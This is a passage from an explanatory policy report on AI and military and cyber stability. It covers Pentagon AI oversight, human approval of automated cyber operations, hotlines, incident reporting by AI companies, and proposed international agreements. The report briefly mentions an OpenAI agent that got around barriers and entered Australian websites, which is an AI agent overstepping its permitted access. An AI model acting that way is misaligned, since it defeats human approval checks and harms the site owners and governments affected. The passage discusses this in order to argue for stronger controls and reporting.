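The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any rule change in response to the incident, though it may have changed internal procedures privately. As Schuler notes, it already had principles requiring military AI to be traceable and reliable. The analyst's chatbot was therefore subject to some rules, but the department applied them poorly.

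The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described part of that weakness in October. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials gave other tasks priority.

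Two later steps have no known connection with the ship, though they sound relevant. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo supporting Donald Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" AI. The memo concerns which products the military buys, and even a good product can misread a cargo list.

Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that an official said in December that the department was creating "very basic" but compulsory AI training. Training could reduce automation bias, but Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it. A short course that taught analysts how to use a chatbot without showing them how it fails might therefore make the problem worse.

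### Limits on automated cyber operations

A government could let an AI agent copy files on its own but require a person to approve any act that changes or disables a system. Telling the agent to follow this rule is a weak safeguard, because agents sometimes get around barriers, as OpenAI's did in Australia. It would be safer to keep destructive code out of the agent's reach until an officer releases it. The officer also needs enough time to understand the request. In the Chinese campaign in 2025, the operators sometimes approved requests after two minutes. Little public evidence exists on how well such approval works, because governments keep these operations secret.

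Stuxnet had an expiry date and other built-in limits, with mixed results. Its narrow choice of target prevented most damage outside Natanz. Its designers also programmed copies on USB drives to delete themselves after infecting three computers, but the worm had other ways to travel and still spread widely.

An off switch can work too. In May 2017 a British researcher largely stopped WannaCry, a worm that had disrupted British hospitals, by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. He had not known that registering the address would stop the worm, and WannaCry's makers may not have intended the address as an off switch.

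The most valuable limit on hacking would be a rule against entering networks that control nuclear weapons. A state can adopt this rule alone and would benefit, because its own cities would be at risk if a rival panicked. But spies want to know when a rival is preparing to launch, and in the cyber-nuclear war game, nearly every team that planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces also planned to hack the system that commands them. Where nuclear and conventional forces share a network, a state might enter it without knowing it was off limits, unless the rival had revealed which networks were.

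India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about physical sites in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, including in 2026, eight months after they fought. The lists cover facilities such as reactors, whose locations are mostly known already. A list of command networks would be far more sensitive, because hackers could use it to find targets.

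### Hotlines and disclosure by AI companies

Once an intrusion has happened, a hotline between governments can help keep the victim from misreading it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake. American aircraft took off to help, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, in case Soviet commanders thought the United States was joining the war.

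In 2013 the United States and Russia added a channel for cyber incidents. States have also named officials to contact in a UN directory that opened in 2024. A list of verified contacts also makes impostors easier to detect, because an official who receives a suspicious phone call can hang up and call the real minister.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. President Johnson's explanation of American aircraft movements was easier to believe because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. When a government denies hacking, the other side has nothing comparable to watch.

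An AI company can sometimes supply the missing evidence, because it has records of what its model did and who was using it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish reports on misuse, and OpenAI says it does this partly to help governments identify and disrupt foreign manipulation. But publication is slow. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI described the campaign against Sanae Takaichi in February 2026, four months after a user first asked ChatGPT for help with it. That delay matters little for an influence campaign that hardly anyone saw, but a government that has found an intruder in a military network may decide within days how to respond.

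Prompt notification matters most when the company's own agent is responsible, and the weeks that OpenAI took to notify Australia would be far too long in a crisis. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the report goes to American officials, not to the foreign government that might retaliate.

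Britain is also introducing a 24-hour deadline for reporting cyber-attacks, through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill covers serious attacks on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. The government would learn of an attack quickly, but the victim often doesn't know who was behind it. The bill does not yet cover government services, although hackers recently attacked the department that runs Britain's welfare system. While investigators were still working on that attack, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools.

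### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and it banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints.

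*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. Governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those deployed in the field, and notify each other about accidents. If a software fault sent a drone across a border, its owner could report the fault through an established channel, and the other side could judge that explanation against information shared earlier.

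The 1972 agreement supports only modest hopes. Horowitz judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". It did not stop deliberate acts, and in 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Horowitz expects a version for autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. Outsiders cannot see how much autonomy a system has, so a state could blame software for an attack it had ordered.

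The proposal would also need to go beyond military systems to cover some of the incidents that have already happened. The agent that entered the Australian websites belonged to a private company, so an agreement limited to armed forces would not have required anyone to report the incident.

### The Biden–Xi statement, UN norms and the Manchester Compact

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out, at least on paper, a machine that launches by itself. It does not cover AI that detects missiles or summarises intelligence for the person deciding, so a president could still order a launch after an AI system had raised a false alarm. It also does not cover conventional attacks or cyber operations against nuclear networks. The United States made a broader commitment in 2022, when it promised human involvement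 in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions.

States that fear losing their weapons in a first strike may have the strongest motive to automate a launch. Horowitz mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, and neither was a party to the statement.

In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One deals directly with misread intrusions, asking governments to consider the wider context and the difficulty of attribution before they respond to an incident. Another asks them not to damage critical infrastructure deliberately. The norms remain voluntary, and they do not ban espionage or mention nuclear command systems. In July 2025 states agreed to continue the discussions in a permanent forum, which was due to begin work in 2026. The forum decides by consensus, so any government can block a stronger rule.

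Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that he would seek agreement on it during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should be kept out of the hands of "bad actors". Quick reporting could shorten the period in which a victim blames the wrong government, but the announcement does not mention military or intelligence uses.

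The British government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The plan therefore depends heavily on other countries, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that it needs the support of the United States and China.

### Verification, secrecy and those outside the agreements

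Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot search every computer for a hidden AI agent, and a state could delete the agent before they arrived. The closest test of an unverifiable cyber agreement came in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets for companies. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. Private security companies could therefore detect a change in behaviour, but not prove its cause.

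Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because information that would reassure a rival would often help it too. A state that explained how its autonomous drones failed might show an enemy how to make them fail or how to build better ones. Horowitz suggests starting with technology that improves safety without improving performance, like the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but says it is unclear how that would work for AI.

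Criminals will not sign agreements, and companies answer to the laws of the countries where they operate, but states can take responsibility for both. Under one of the UN norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. Russia showed that it could act against criminals on its territory in January 2022, when it arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. That cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine about six weeks later.
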